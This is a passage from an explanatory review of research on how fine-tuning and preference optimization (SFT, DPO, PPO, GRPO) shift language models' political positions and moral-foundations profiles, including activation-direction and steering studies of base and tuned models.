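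To test this explanation, the researchers made a dataset with a much stronger contrast. For 9,453 prompts, a language model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers marked the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The table shows how much the preferred position gained in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after it had been trained on WildChat.

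| | Support, when preferred | Opposition, when preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion, DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Abortion, PPO | –0.01 | +0.01 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Immigration, PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |

DPO could reverse a model's position on abortion depending only on which answers were labeled as preferred.

The comparison between methods is less convincing. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effects to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they found that weakening it allowed larger changes. But they followed published recommendations for each method's settings, which gave DPO a learning rate twenty times higher than PPO's or SimPO's. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model, so it may explain some of DPO's advantage.

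The small effect of HH-RLHF is some evidence that harmlessness training does not strongly reshape moral profiles. This evidence is not decisive, because the dataset mixes helpfulness with harmlessness and the test measured positions on public issues. Harmlessness training might, for example, teach a model to prefer a polite refusal to an insult. That could make the model rate cruelty as more wrong without changing its position on abortion.

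### From mixed opinions to a one-sided model

Real training data contains a mix of opinions, and a moderate majority can have a surprisingly large effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by controlling the mixture. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers, using pairs of groups that differed in party (such as Democrats and Republicans), education or religion. For each pair, they made eleven datasets in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

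The researchers used these datasets to train three base models along five paths, all starting with SFT. One path stopped there, one added DPO, and another added group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model samples several answers and learns from the differences in their rewards. The last two added both DPO and GRPO, in opposite orders. In the main comparison, the earlier stages used a balanced dataset, and only the final stage used the mixture being tested.

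To measure the result, they counted how many of the model's answers matched each group's majority:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match the first and second group. The amplification score compares the agreement with p, the first group's share of the training data. It equals agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5. For example, suppose 70% of the data are Democratic answers, and the trained model matches Democrats on 85 questions and Republicans on 15. Its agreement is 0.85 and its amplification score is 0.15, so the model is more one-sided than its data.

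On questions whose meaning was covered in training, all five training paths amplified the imbalance in the data. The amplification was smallest for the two paths that ended in GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The models then still favored the majority group, but roughly in proportion to its share of the data.

The amplification remained when the researchers used each model's full answer probabilities, so recording only the most likely answer cannot fully explain it. Recording only that answer can exaggerate a model's leaning, because a model with a probability of 0.7 for the Democratic answer to every question would match Democrats every time.

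The models also moved toward the majority group on questions not covered in training, but less strongly. The mixture mattered mainly between 30% and 70%, and more extreme mixtures had little additional effect. The shift on untrained questions is the best evidence here that models carry a preference over to new questions. If the same applies to moral judgments, harmlessness data that favor care and fairness could affect answers to questionnaire items that resemble nothing in the data.

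The experiments do not show how far the models moved from their original opinions. Before training, all three base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so Liu, Xu and colleagues did not treat these answers as opinions.

### Removing a preference that a model already has

The order of the training stages also matters when developers try to undo an earlier preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues used SFT to produce eleven versions of a Llama model whose answers ranged from almost completely Republican to almost completely Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset brought every version back to equal agreement with the two parties.

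DPO on a balanced dataset left the models close to where they started. To make a strongly Democratic model neutral, the DPO data had to contain a clear majority of Republican answers. On some training paths that included GRPO, no mixture of Democratic and Republican answers restored equal agreement.

The tuning formula helps explain the difference. In balanced comparisons, raters prefer each answer equally often, so both earn the same reward and the model keeps its existing probabilities. At a β of 1, lowering an answer's share from 90% to 50% requires its reward to be about 2.2 lower than the other answer's. In the standard preference model behind DPO, that gap means raters choose the other answer nine times out of ten. SFT instead teaches the model to imitate the mix of answers in the data, so a balanced dataset moves the model toward an even split.

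A base or SFT model that gives care far more weight than purity would probably keep that profile through preference optimization that treats the two equally. An assistant's profile could therefore come from an early training stage even if only a later stage was designed to affect values.

Preferences can also pass from one model to another through data that contain no opinions. In one experiment, researchers had strongly partisan models answer ordinary questions, including grade-school math problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models shifted toward the partisan model's side in every combination the researchers tested. Developers often train models on the output of other models, so an assistant might acquire part of its moral profile this way, though no one has tested this with moral foundations.

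Two models with the same agreement score on a questionnaire can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. The researchers added to the prompt a statement attributing the opposing group's answer to some source. In models that were neutral after both of their two training stages, this flipped 21% of the answers that had matched the group they leaned toward. In models that had favored the same party after both stages, it flipped at most 2%.

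### Moral reasoning before and after DPO

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares moral reasoning in released models at two stages of training. The models responded to 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes could save only one of two groups of people. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist, meaning they appeal to outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight are deontological, meaning they appeal to duties or principles, such as treating people equally, protecting the vulnerable or following the law.

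The researchers had versions of four models saved after SFT and after DPO. The table shows the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so a lower number means relatively more appeals to duty.

| | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | –0.10 |
| Tülu 3 70B | –0.07 | –0.12 |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 |

After DPO, the three larger models gave more reasons based on duty, while the smallest gave more based on outcomes. Samway and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may reinforce moral rules in larger models. But the three larger models all come from the Allen Institute for AI and the smallest comes from the chipmaker AMD, so size is only one possible reason for the exception.

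All four models saved the larger group more often after DPO, even the three that gave more reasons based on duty. DPO may therefore have changed how the models justify a choice separately from how they make it.

Duty-based reasons do not all correspond to the same group of moral foundations. Protecting the vulnerable is closest to care and equal treatment to fairness, which are both individualizing foundations, while following the law is closest to authority, a binding foundation. A rise in the combined share of duty-based reasons could therefore widen or narrow the gap between the two groups, depending on which reasons became more common. Like other comparisons of training stages, the study does not isolate the effect of safety training.

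### What the preference data reward

If harmlessness training favors care and fairness, preferred answers should express those concerns more often than rejected ones. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed audit of Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF data, does not quite test this. Five annotators labeled 6,501 texts from the dataset, assigning each text one of seven values.

| Value | Share of texts |
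|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human rights and animal rights | 3.1% |

More than two-thirds of the texts were mainly about finding or providing information. Empathy, well-being and justice, the categories closest to care and fairness, together made up only about 15%. This share is weak evidence of how much the data promote those foundations, because the categories match them poorly. Obi and colleagues place the duty to avoid harm under duty and accountability, so some of the most relevant texts may be there. They have no separate category for loyalty or purity.

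A larger problem is that the audit pools preferred and rejected answers. Suppose justice appears in 3% of the texts. Training would strongly reward talk of justice if all of those texts were preferred answers, but not at all if they were evenly split between preferred and rejected ones. The audit therefore describes the text a model is trained on, while the effect on the model's values depends on how the two answers in each pair differ.

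In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the opinion mixtures, looked for such differences in six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. They searched for pairs in which one answer fits a particular value clearly better than the other. Of the 66 values they started with, 49 had enough pairs for a separate set of 4,000 each, and the other 17 were too rare.

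Pairs with a clear contrast in values therefore exist, but they are uncommon enough that Bhatia and colleagues found little contrast in the typical pair. But the search doesn't show which answer the original raters usually preferred. If they chose the more caring answer in only half of the pairs, the effects would tend to cancel out.

A more direct audit would estimate how much each moral foundation contributes to the reward. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal for training models on the values of many different people, contains a suitable formula. It gives each response a score on each of the six MFQ-2 foundations, and treats a rater's reward as a weighted sum:

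reward = Σ w × s, over the six foundations

Here s is the response's score on a foundation and w is the rater's weight for that foundation. In an invented example, one response to the employee's joke stresses that he betrayed his colleagues, scoring 0.8 on loyalty and 0.2 on care. Another stresses that nobody was hurt, scoring 0.1 on loyalty and 0.6 on care. A rater with a weight of 0.5 for loyalty and 1.0 for care would give the first a reward of 0.60 and the second 0.65. If the rater's weight for loyalty were also 1.0, the rewards would be 1.00 and 0.70, and the rater would prefer the first response instead.

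Researchers could use the choices in a preference dataset to estimate the weight given to each moral foundation, separately for the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Higher weights for care and fairness in the harmlessness comparisons would be good evidence that harmlessness training rewards those foundations.

### Why the wording of the rules is a poor guide

Developers now also publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which succeeded the short lists of principles from 2022. For their experiment, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues started with 211 values that an earlier team had extracted from Anthropic's constitution, and kept the 66 that were concrete and could be tested in a single scenario.

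They trained copies of four base models on one value at a time, using either SFT or DPO. They then measured how each copy's choices changed in scenarios where two values conflict. If a model's support for some other value rises from a to b, the effect is:

(b – a) / (1 – a)

If support falls from a to b, the effect is (b – a) / a. If support rises, the effect is the fraction of the remaining distance to full support that training closes. For example, if a model follows a value in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training and 80% afterward, the effect is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5.

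Training on one value often changed others. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would affect the other (correlation 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied the two values gave the best predictions (correlation 0.45).

This makes it risky to predict a moral profile from a list of rules. A rule about discrimination could change a model's purity score without mentioning purity, and a rule about obeying the law might leave its authority score unchanged. Side effects can also be harmful. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

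### Could training for balance explain the profiles?

Developers may also reward balanced answers so that an assistant avoids taking sides on contested moral questions. The model might then learn to choose ratings near the middle of the scale, which could change its moral profile without increasing the weight it gives to harm.

The direction of the change depends on which questions the model treats as contested. In the table's invented example, training for balance moves a score on the MFQ-30's scale from 0 to 5 halfway to the midpoint of 2.5.

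| | Care and fairness, average | Loyalty, authority and purity, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Balance on every question | 3.25 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Balance on the binding questions only | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A model that is cautious about everything ends up with a narrower gap, but one that is cautious only about disputed questions could end up with a wider one. Hardly anyone defends cruelty, while many people disagree about chastity, patriotism and obedience, so such a model could keep its high care score and give lower scores on the binding foundations. The hypothesis about harmlessness training predicts much the same widening.

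Some of the questionnaire results fit this explanation. The fifteen tuned models in the study by Costa and colleagues averaged almost exactly the midpoint on loyalty and authority. However, the Norwegian averages are also close to the midpoint, so a model with ordinary human views would score about the same. GPT-4.1 scored far below the midpoint on loyalty and purity, which a pull toward the middle cannot explain unless its scores were even lower before tuning.

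On the vignettes' scale, the midpoint rating of 2 out of 4 still condemns the act, so a model that tends to avoid judging might give a rating closer to 0. Training for balance could therefore explain why models are lenient toward disloyal acts, but it would do so by making them condemn less readily rather than by pulling their ratings toward the midpoint.

The experiments by Bhatia and colleagues come closest to testing this explanation, and their results are mixed. SFT on WildChat made models much more neutral, which shows that neutrality can come from training data. But preference optimization with UltraFeedback made them less neutral on abortion, immigration and climate change with all three methods the researchers used, so common preference data do not always favor balanced answers. The researchers measured written answers about public issues, but a model that writes a neutral essay on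 abortion may still give a definite rating to a questionnaire item about chastity.

The care items on the MFQ-30 can be used to compare the two explanations, because some are more controversial than others. Most people agree that cruelty is relevant to morality, but they disagree about whether killing a human being can ever be right. If training for balance is responsible, tuning should move the score on the killing item toward the middle of the scale and leave the score on the cruelty item high. If harmlessness training makes a model more concerned about harm in general, both scores should rise.

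## What tuning changes inside the network

Questionnaires and vignettes measure only a model's answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers the network computes as it reads a text, then compare a base model with its tuned version. In base models, these numbers already differ depending on which of the five foundations the text involves. Tuning changes how clear these differences are, but its effects vary between model families and do not follow the split between individualizing and binding foundations.

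### Finding a foundation in the activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, each list has 4,096 numbers. Scenarios about purity may shift the whole list in a consistent way, even if no single number represents purity.

To find this shift, a researcher has the model read many purity scenarios and averages the activations at the last token of each. The researcher does the same for a set of contrast scenarios and subtracts the second average from the first:

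v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

Here a is the average activation for the purity scenarios, b is the average for the contrast scenarios, and ‖a − b‖ is the length of the difference between them. Dividing by this length leaves only a direction, v. The position of a new text along that direction is its projection:

s = v · h

Here h is the text's activation. The dot means multiplying each number in v by the matching number in h and adding the results.

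Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the purity scenarios average (4, 3) and the contrast scenarios average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the purity direction, (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the projections of the two averages and of two invented posts onto this direction.

| | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average purity scenario | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
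| Average contrast scenario | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Post about a desecrated grave | (3, 3) | 4.2 |
| Post about a parking space | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

The post about the grave is much further along the purity direction than the post about parking.

What the purity direction represents depends on the examples it is contrasted with. Subtracting the average for other moral violations leaves what distinguishes purity violations from them. Subtracting the average for harmless oddities, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, also leaves whatever all moral violations have in common.

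### Seven base models and their tuned versions

Yu and colleagues used this method in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which they released in January 2026 and later revised. They studied seven matched pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen2.5, and one each of Qwen3 and Mistral.

The researchers began with the moral foundations vignettes and had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, for a total of over 200 scenarios per foundation. Their main analysis contrasted these with breaches of social convention, a set they had enlarged in a similar way. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. If the purity direction captures purity, posts about purity should project further along it than the comparison posts do. They measured the separation between the two groups of posts roughly in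 standard deviations.

Each of the seven base models separated posts on all five foundations, with separations ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. The models had therefore learned to distinguish the foundations through text prediction alone.

"Separable" is a fairly weak claim here because the groups overlap a great deal. Authority had the highest median separation, 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, 0.24. At these levels, a randomly chosen authority post projects further than a comparison post about 61% of the time, and a loyalty post about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For each combination, the researchers reported the layer with the largest separation in the expected direction, which makes the results look somewhat stronger than they would at a typical layer.

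The table shows how the separations changed after tuning.

| Matched pair | Change in separation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care up by 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | Purity up by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five foundations down, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Qwen3 30B | Smaller changes, mostly down |

Care rose in the smaller Llama model, as one might expect if training had made the model more sensitive to harm. But Mistral's largest gain was on purity, and the smaller Qwen2.5 model lost separation on care and fairness as well as on the binding foundations.

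The comparison slightly favors the base models, because the researchers measured both versions at the layer where the base model did best. This choice could explain some of the decreases in the Qwen models. But the pattern was similar when they measured each version at its own best layer. The tuned Llama and Mistral models had higher peaks than their base versions, while the tuned Qwen2.5 models mostly had lower or comparable ones.

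Tuning also made the Llama models more consistent from layer to layer. In 33% of the layers of the 8-billion-parameter base model, the moral posts projected less far along the directions than the comparison posts did, the opposite of what should happen. After tuning, the share fell to 4%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it fell from 25% to 3%.

### Why separation is not endorsement

A large separation on purity shows that a model's activations distinguish purity from ordinary topics, but not that the model gives purity much weight in its moral ratings. A base model and its tuned version could both place the man with the frozen chicken far along the purity direction, yet one could rate his act extremely wrong and the other harmless. Because a model can represent purity clearly and still rate violations of it mildly, Mistral's gain does not mean that tuning made it condemn those violations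 more strongly.

The same caution applies to Yu and colleagues' finer analysis of the smaller Llama model, which used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to describe an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large list. A feature often responds to a recognizable kind of text, such as descriptions of physical suffering. The researchers measured how closely the best-matching features lined up with each foundation's direction. The closest matches were for fairness and loyalty in the base model, and for care and purity in the tuned model.

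This change replaces one individualizing and one binding foundation with another of each, so it is not a general shift toward the individualizing side. It may not be an effect of tuning, because the researchers used a different existing autoencoder for each version of the model. The two autoencoders were trained on different texts and selected features differently, and either difference could change how well the features match a direction. Applying both autoencoders to both versions would help separate their effects from the effect of tuning.

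### Steering the questionnaire scores

To find out whether the directions affect a model's answers, Yu and colleagues added them to the activations while the model answered the MFQ-2:

new activation = old activation + α × v

A positive α pushes the activation toward the foundation, and a negative α pushes it away. The researchers measured each push as a fraction of the activation's usual length, up to 0.2 in either direction. These pushes lowered the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points, so they did not seriously damage the models.

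In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering changed the questionnaire score in the expected direction and almost in proportion to the steering strength. Tuning strengthened this effect in Llama and Mistral. The slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in the smaller Llama model and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral. At a slope of 2.62, the strongest steering raises a score by about half a point on the 1-to-5 scale. In all four Qwen pairs, the effect was two to four times weaker after tuning.

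If steering has less effect after tuning, the answer may depend less on the direction, or the model may just be more certain of its rating. When a model puts nearly all its probability on a single rating, a small push along the direction will hardly change the expected score.

The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded most to steering on care, followed by fairness and purity almost equally. Loyalty responded less than half as much as purity, and authority about half as much as loyalty. The difference in this model is therefore between purity and the other two binding foundations. Steering with the ten best-matching sparse features instead of the overall direction affected loyalty and authority more clearly. The researchers suggest that tuning partly merged these concerns with ordinary social norms rather than erasing them.

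The main experiment measured each direction's effect only on its own foundation, so a purity direction that made the model agree more with every statement would also have passed. A second experiment gives better evidence of relative shifts because it used a direction running from authority to care. Pushing the models toward care should make them value universalism and benevolence more, and tradition and conformity less. Across six such measures and 14 models, 76% of the changes had the predicted sign, though the measures overlap, so the 84 results are not independent. The models' descriptions of their own politics moved the predicted way in only 4 of the 14.

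To calculate these effects, Yu and colleagues had to score all seven matched pairs on the MFQ-2 without steering, but they report the changes from those scores rather than the scores themselves. The unsteered scores would give the direct before-and-after comparison that other studies lack, provided the base models could pass control items.

### A distinction the base model does not seem to use

A model can represent a distinction that has little or no effect on its answers. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), which compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B. They described each of 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* in three ways, one sympathetic to the person acting, one condemning and one neutral. This framing differs from a moral foundation because the event stays the same in all three descriptions.

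The researchers asked whether the actions were justified and compared the scores, called logits, that the model gave to "Yes" and "No":

shift = (Yes − No) for the sympathetic version − (Yes − No) for the condemning version

A positive shift means the sympathetic version made the model more likely to answer that the actions were justified. The table shows the results for the two versions of Gemma.

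| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in telling sympathetic from condemning versions | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift in the verdict | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Alignment of framing and verdict at the same layer | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The first row comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's activations. The probe distinguished the two framings almost as well in the base model as in the tuned one, but the framing had no reliable effect on the base model's verdict. The tuned model overwhelmingly favored "No" on average when the framing was condemning, and was about evenly split between "Yes" and "No" when it was sympathetic.

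The last row is the cosine of the angle between the direction from the condemning to the sympathetic versions and the direction from "No" to "Yes". A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The angle was about 87 degrees in the base model and 72 degrees in the tuned model. When the researchers replaced the output of each of ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) with its average, the tuned model's shift fell from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads did not reduce the shift.

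Konrad and colleagues conclude that the model represents the framing both before and after tuning but uses it differently afterward. Nine other tuned models also gave more favorable verdicts on the sympathetic versions, but the before-and-after comparison covers only one Gemma pair.

As with the questionnaires, the base model may not have been answering the question, in which case its preference between "Yes" and "No" was not a judgment. This could explain part of the result. Asking the model yes-or-no questions with obvious answers would help check whether it was answering.

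Moral content can affect a base model's verdict when the task suits the model. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave seven base models and their tuned versions short phrases to complete, such as one about comforting or mocking a crying child that ended with "is morally". In all 14 models, they found attention heads that changed whether the model favored a word of approval or disapproval. Their phrases differed in what a person did, while Konrad and colleagues changed only how the story presented it, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that the base Gemma model's lack of response may depend on the question format or on how subtle the framing was.

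Tuning does not always make a model's answers depend more on what it represents. Steering had a stronger effect on the tuned Llama and Mistral models than on their untuned versions, which fits the pattern in Gemma, but it had a weaker effect on the tuned model in all four Qwen pairs.

Readers could easily mistake this kind of change for a new value. Suppose a base model already represents the employee's joke to competitors as disloyal, but this representation does not affect its rating. If tuning connects the two, the model's loyalty score will rise even though it has learned nothing new about loyalty. Tuning could also weaken a connection, which would make the model more lenient without making it worse at recognizing betrayal.

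Some evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning makes most of these changes. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined how 13 open models represent six moral systems, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The directions representing these systems were already present in base models, and supervised fine-tuning reshaped them more than later preference training did. The study covered moral systems rather than moral foundations, but its result agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning changes models' political positions more than common preference data do.

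### Six directions in base models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) examines how the foundations relate to one another before any tuning. It covers three base models from the Allen Institute for AI and includes liberty as a sixth foundation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation, each with a moral sentence and a similar neutral one. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones, then used the direction that best separated them.

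In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the directions for the six moral foundations had an average cosine of about 0.26 with one another, an angle of roughly 75 degrees. The cosines would be near 1 if the model detected only "something moral" and near 0 if the foundations were unrelated. Six non-moral distinctions, such as past or present tense and formal or informal language, had an average cosine of only 0.013. The foundations are therefore mostly distinct but have something in common that the other distinctions lack.

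Their common feature could be morality, but it could also be emotion, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson raises this possibility and proposes a control with emotional but non-moral sentences, but did not run it.

The directions did not clearly divide into individualizing and binding groups. At one representative layer, with liberty counted as individualizing, the average cosine was about 0.265 within the groups and 0.26 between them. The statistical test was too weak to show whether the division is real. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory could not have given a p-value below 0.10.

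Yu and colleagues also failed to find the two groups when they compared the foundations with one another. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 of their models, as the theory predicts, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them. Purity was far from the other foundations in 12 as well.

The groups are absent in both base and tuned models, so a change in the gap between individualizing and binding scores may not correspond to any single change inside the network. Tuning could produce the same gap by changing how the answers depend on several unrelated directions.

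### Several moral concerns or one?

These studies bear on the dispute between moral foundations theory and Schein and Gray's view that morality is based on harm. Yu and colleagues argue that if harm were the only dimension of morality, a model trained on human writing should represent morality along a single axis. They found several directions instead, and steering the model along them changed the corresponding questionnaire scores. They think this supports theories with several distinct moral concerns.

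Their best evidence is the distance between purity and the other foundations. In the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, purity and authority were separated by 0.82, while loyalty and authority were separated by only 0.07. If safety training had taught models to treat every violation as a kind of harm, we might expect purity to end up close to care. It is fairly close in the tuned Qwen3 model, at 0.19, but not in most of the tuned models.

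However, a model can separate topics without having a moral principle for each. Posts about cooking and posts about football would also have different directions, because they use different words. Schein and Gray can accept that people discuss unchastity and treason in different terms, since their claim is about why people condemn them.

Several results suggest that vocabulary and topic explain much of the separation. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, probes for all six foundations were at least 87.5% accurate in the earliest layers, where activations still depend heavily on individual words. The test sets were small, but layers this early probably don't yet represent what makes an act wrong.

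The sparse features that Yu and colleagues matched to foundations often seem to be about topics too. One feature classified under care responds to descriptions of healthy, low-calorie food. One under authority responds to mentions of assistants and their job titles, and one under purity responds to the religious education of Christian children. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to suggest these classifications, and human reviewers checked them. Yu and colleagues found no features they could confidently assign to loyalty, perhaps because they searched only 50,000 documents.

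To test the effect of vocabulary, Liga and colleagues showed models the same phrases with and without the word "morally". Most of the sparse features they had identified as moral responded more to that word than to what the phrase was about.

The steering results are the best evidence against this objection. Yu and colleagues derived the purity direction from scenarios about disgusting acts, and steering with it raised agreement with questionnaire statements about matters such as chastity. The scenarios and statements have little wording in common, so the direction must capture more than a few shared words. But it could still represent a broad topic, and pushing a model toward a topic might make it rate statements about that topic as more important.

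Finding separate directions also doesn't show how a model reaches a verdict. In the study by Liga and colleagues, the attention heads that affected moral judgments accounted for about the same share of the effect on judgments of prudence, manners, taste and reasoning. The ratio between the moral and non-moral shares was 1.00 when the phrase ended in "morally" and 0.90 without that word. Removing these heads weakened both kinds of judgment by a fifth to a quarter.

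The models reach verdicts on different subjects through the same components, which seem to serve evaluation in general rather than the detection of harm. This sharing resembles the harm-based view, but the components also help the models judge whether a mural is ugly or a conclusion is unjustified, and neither has an obvious victim.

The models can also identify which standard applies to a phrase. When Liga and colleagues asked them to choose among five standards, they agreed with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. Removing the direction associated with morality weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way, and had less effect on other verdicts. The moral category therefore has a small influence of its own. The study did not compare the foundations with one another, so it cannot show whether purity and care have separate influences.

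*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found a similar combination for moral systems. Each system had its own direction, but the directions could partly replace one another in producing a verdict. If moral foundations work the same way, a model could represent five concerns separately and still combine them into something close to a single judgment of right and wrong. Yu and colleagues caution in their appendix that their comparisons among the foundations do not directly test the theory as an account of human morality.

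A fairer test of the harm-based view would keep the topic fixed. Researchers could collect purity scenarios that people find equally degrading but unequally harmful, and derive a harm direction from the difference. They could then remove that direction while a model judges the man with the frozen chicken. If the judgment is based on perceived harm, the model should rate his act as much less wrong. If purity is a separate concern, the rating should hardly change, but removing a purity direction derived in the same way should lower it.

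Running this test on matched pairs would also help explain what tuning does. If the harm direction had a stronger effect after tuning, that would be good evidence that the model had come to rely more on harm in its judgments, even if its purity score had stayed the same.
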